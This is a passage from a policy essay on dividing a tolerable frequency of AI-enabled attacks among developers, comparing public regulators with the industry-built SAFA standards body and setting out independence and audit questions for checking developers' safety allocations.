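The main argument for public leadership is that the tolerated risk has to be divided among developers. If society tolerates one attack per century from all AI models together, only a body with authority over every developer can assign each one a share. A public body can also require information from DNA suppliers that they would not give an AI company, and it already runs or oversees much of the outbreak response. The people who bear the risk can also vote out a government, but not a developer's board.

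Some developers accept part of this. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on capabilities. In November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing adequate safeguards before they cross each threshold. OpenAI thinks society should set these limits, but its proposal doesn't specify how they would be enforced or what role governments would have.

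The usual objection to governments carrying out the allocation is that they lack the competence. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt whether the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, has the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex systems. Governments can also fail to act. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. A national regulator also has no authority over a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

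The objection about competence is much weaker against a regulator that sets the target and lets the developer divide it within the system than against one that tries to calculate every failure fraction itself. Nuclear regulators roughly follow the first approach. They publish risk targets, the operator designs the protection and remains responsible for it, and the regulator can refuse a licence if the evidence is poor. An AI regulator could set a tolerable frequency for a few hazardous events, give each developer a share of it and tell developers how much risk reduction to assume from outside defences. Each developer would allocate the remaining risk reduction between training and system-level safeguards, and put the conditions for deployers in a safety manual.

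Under this arrangement the regulator would need fewer specialists, but someone in government would still have to judge how many AI-enabled attacks are tolerable and state the number publicly, which a minister may be reluctant to do. Targets could also be wrong by a factor of ten, for the same reasons that developers' estimates are. But even a wrong target would apply to every developer, so none could gain an advantage by choosing a weaker one, and researchers could challenge it because it would be public.

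Several developers are building a standards body of their own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would operate without government oversight and which the companies hope to launch by early 2027. According to 李, SAFA would support third-party testing before deployment, set incident-reporting rules, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments and accredit auditors.

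SAFA could standardize the measurement of safeguards better than anyone else. If it defined standard attackers, with fixed skills, tools and hours, and a standard way to measure each safeguard on what the previous one let through, developers could compare their failure fractions. It would be a poor choice for setting the tolerable risk, because its founders would be deciding how much risk their own products may cause. The first plans for SAFA also leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to smaller competitors.

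### Who checks the result

IEC 61508 requires the people who assess functional safety to be more independent when the stakes are higher. For SIL 1, an independent person within the same organisation is enough, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. An AI allocation could follow the same principle. A developer's own staff might check a factor of 3 for a minor measure, but an outside organisation should check a factor of 50 that decides whether the model is released.

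At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision that the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. These reviewers have better access than outsiders, but they belong to the organisation whose product they are assessing. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access. That would solve much of the problem of outsiders' lack of access, provided the evaluators may publish unwelcome findings and Anthropic can't choose their replacements.

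Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their value for an allocation will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, the developer can pass with a framework that never mentions a tolerable frequency. An auditor who wanted to test the allocation would look at the places where the arithmetic most often goes wrong:

- Did testers measure the model's refusals with the filters switched off?
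- Does each later failure fraction refer to what got past the earlier measures?
- Which outside defences did the developer credit, and do the people who run them know?
- Do deployers actually meet the conditions in the safety manual?
- Who recalculates the allocation when a measure gets worse, and how quickly?

Auditors can answer these questions without being able to build a frontier model, but they need raw test records, because a summary can repeat the developer's mistake. Outsiders lack such records for some current measures of progress. For example, OpenAI wants to base its proposed thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The values it has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such values are hard to compare between companies.

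Another difficulty is that a yearly audit could cover three or four models that the developer has already replaced. Auditors would have to examine the process that produces each allocation, sample past allocations and test the current model directly. Developers could also be required to notify auditors whenever they switch off a safeguard or change a credit by more than a set factor, so that auditors don't learn of it months later.

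The auditor also needs to report to someone who can act. The staff who received the first alert before the Hugging Face intrusion let the test continue, and a developer can likewise fail to act on an audit report that no one else receives. If the report also goes to a regulator that can suspend a release, the developer has to correct the allocation or defend it.
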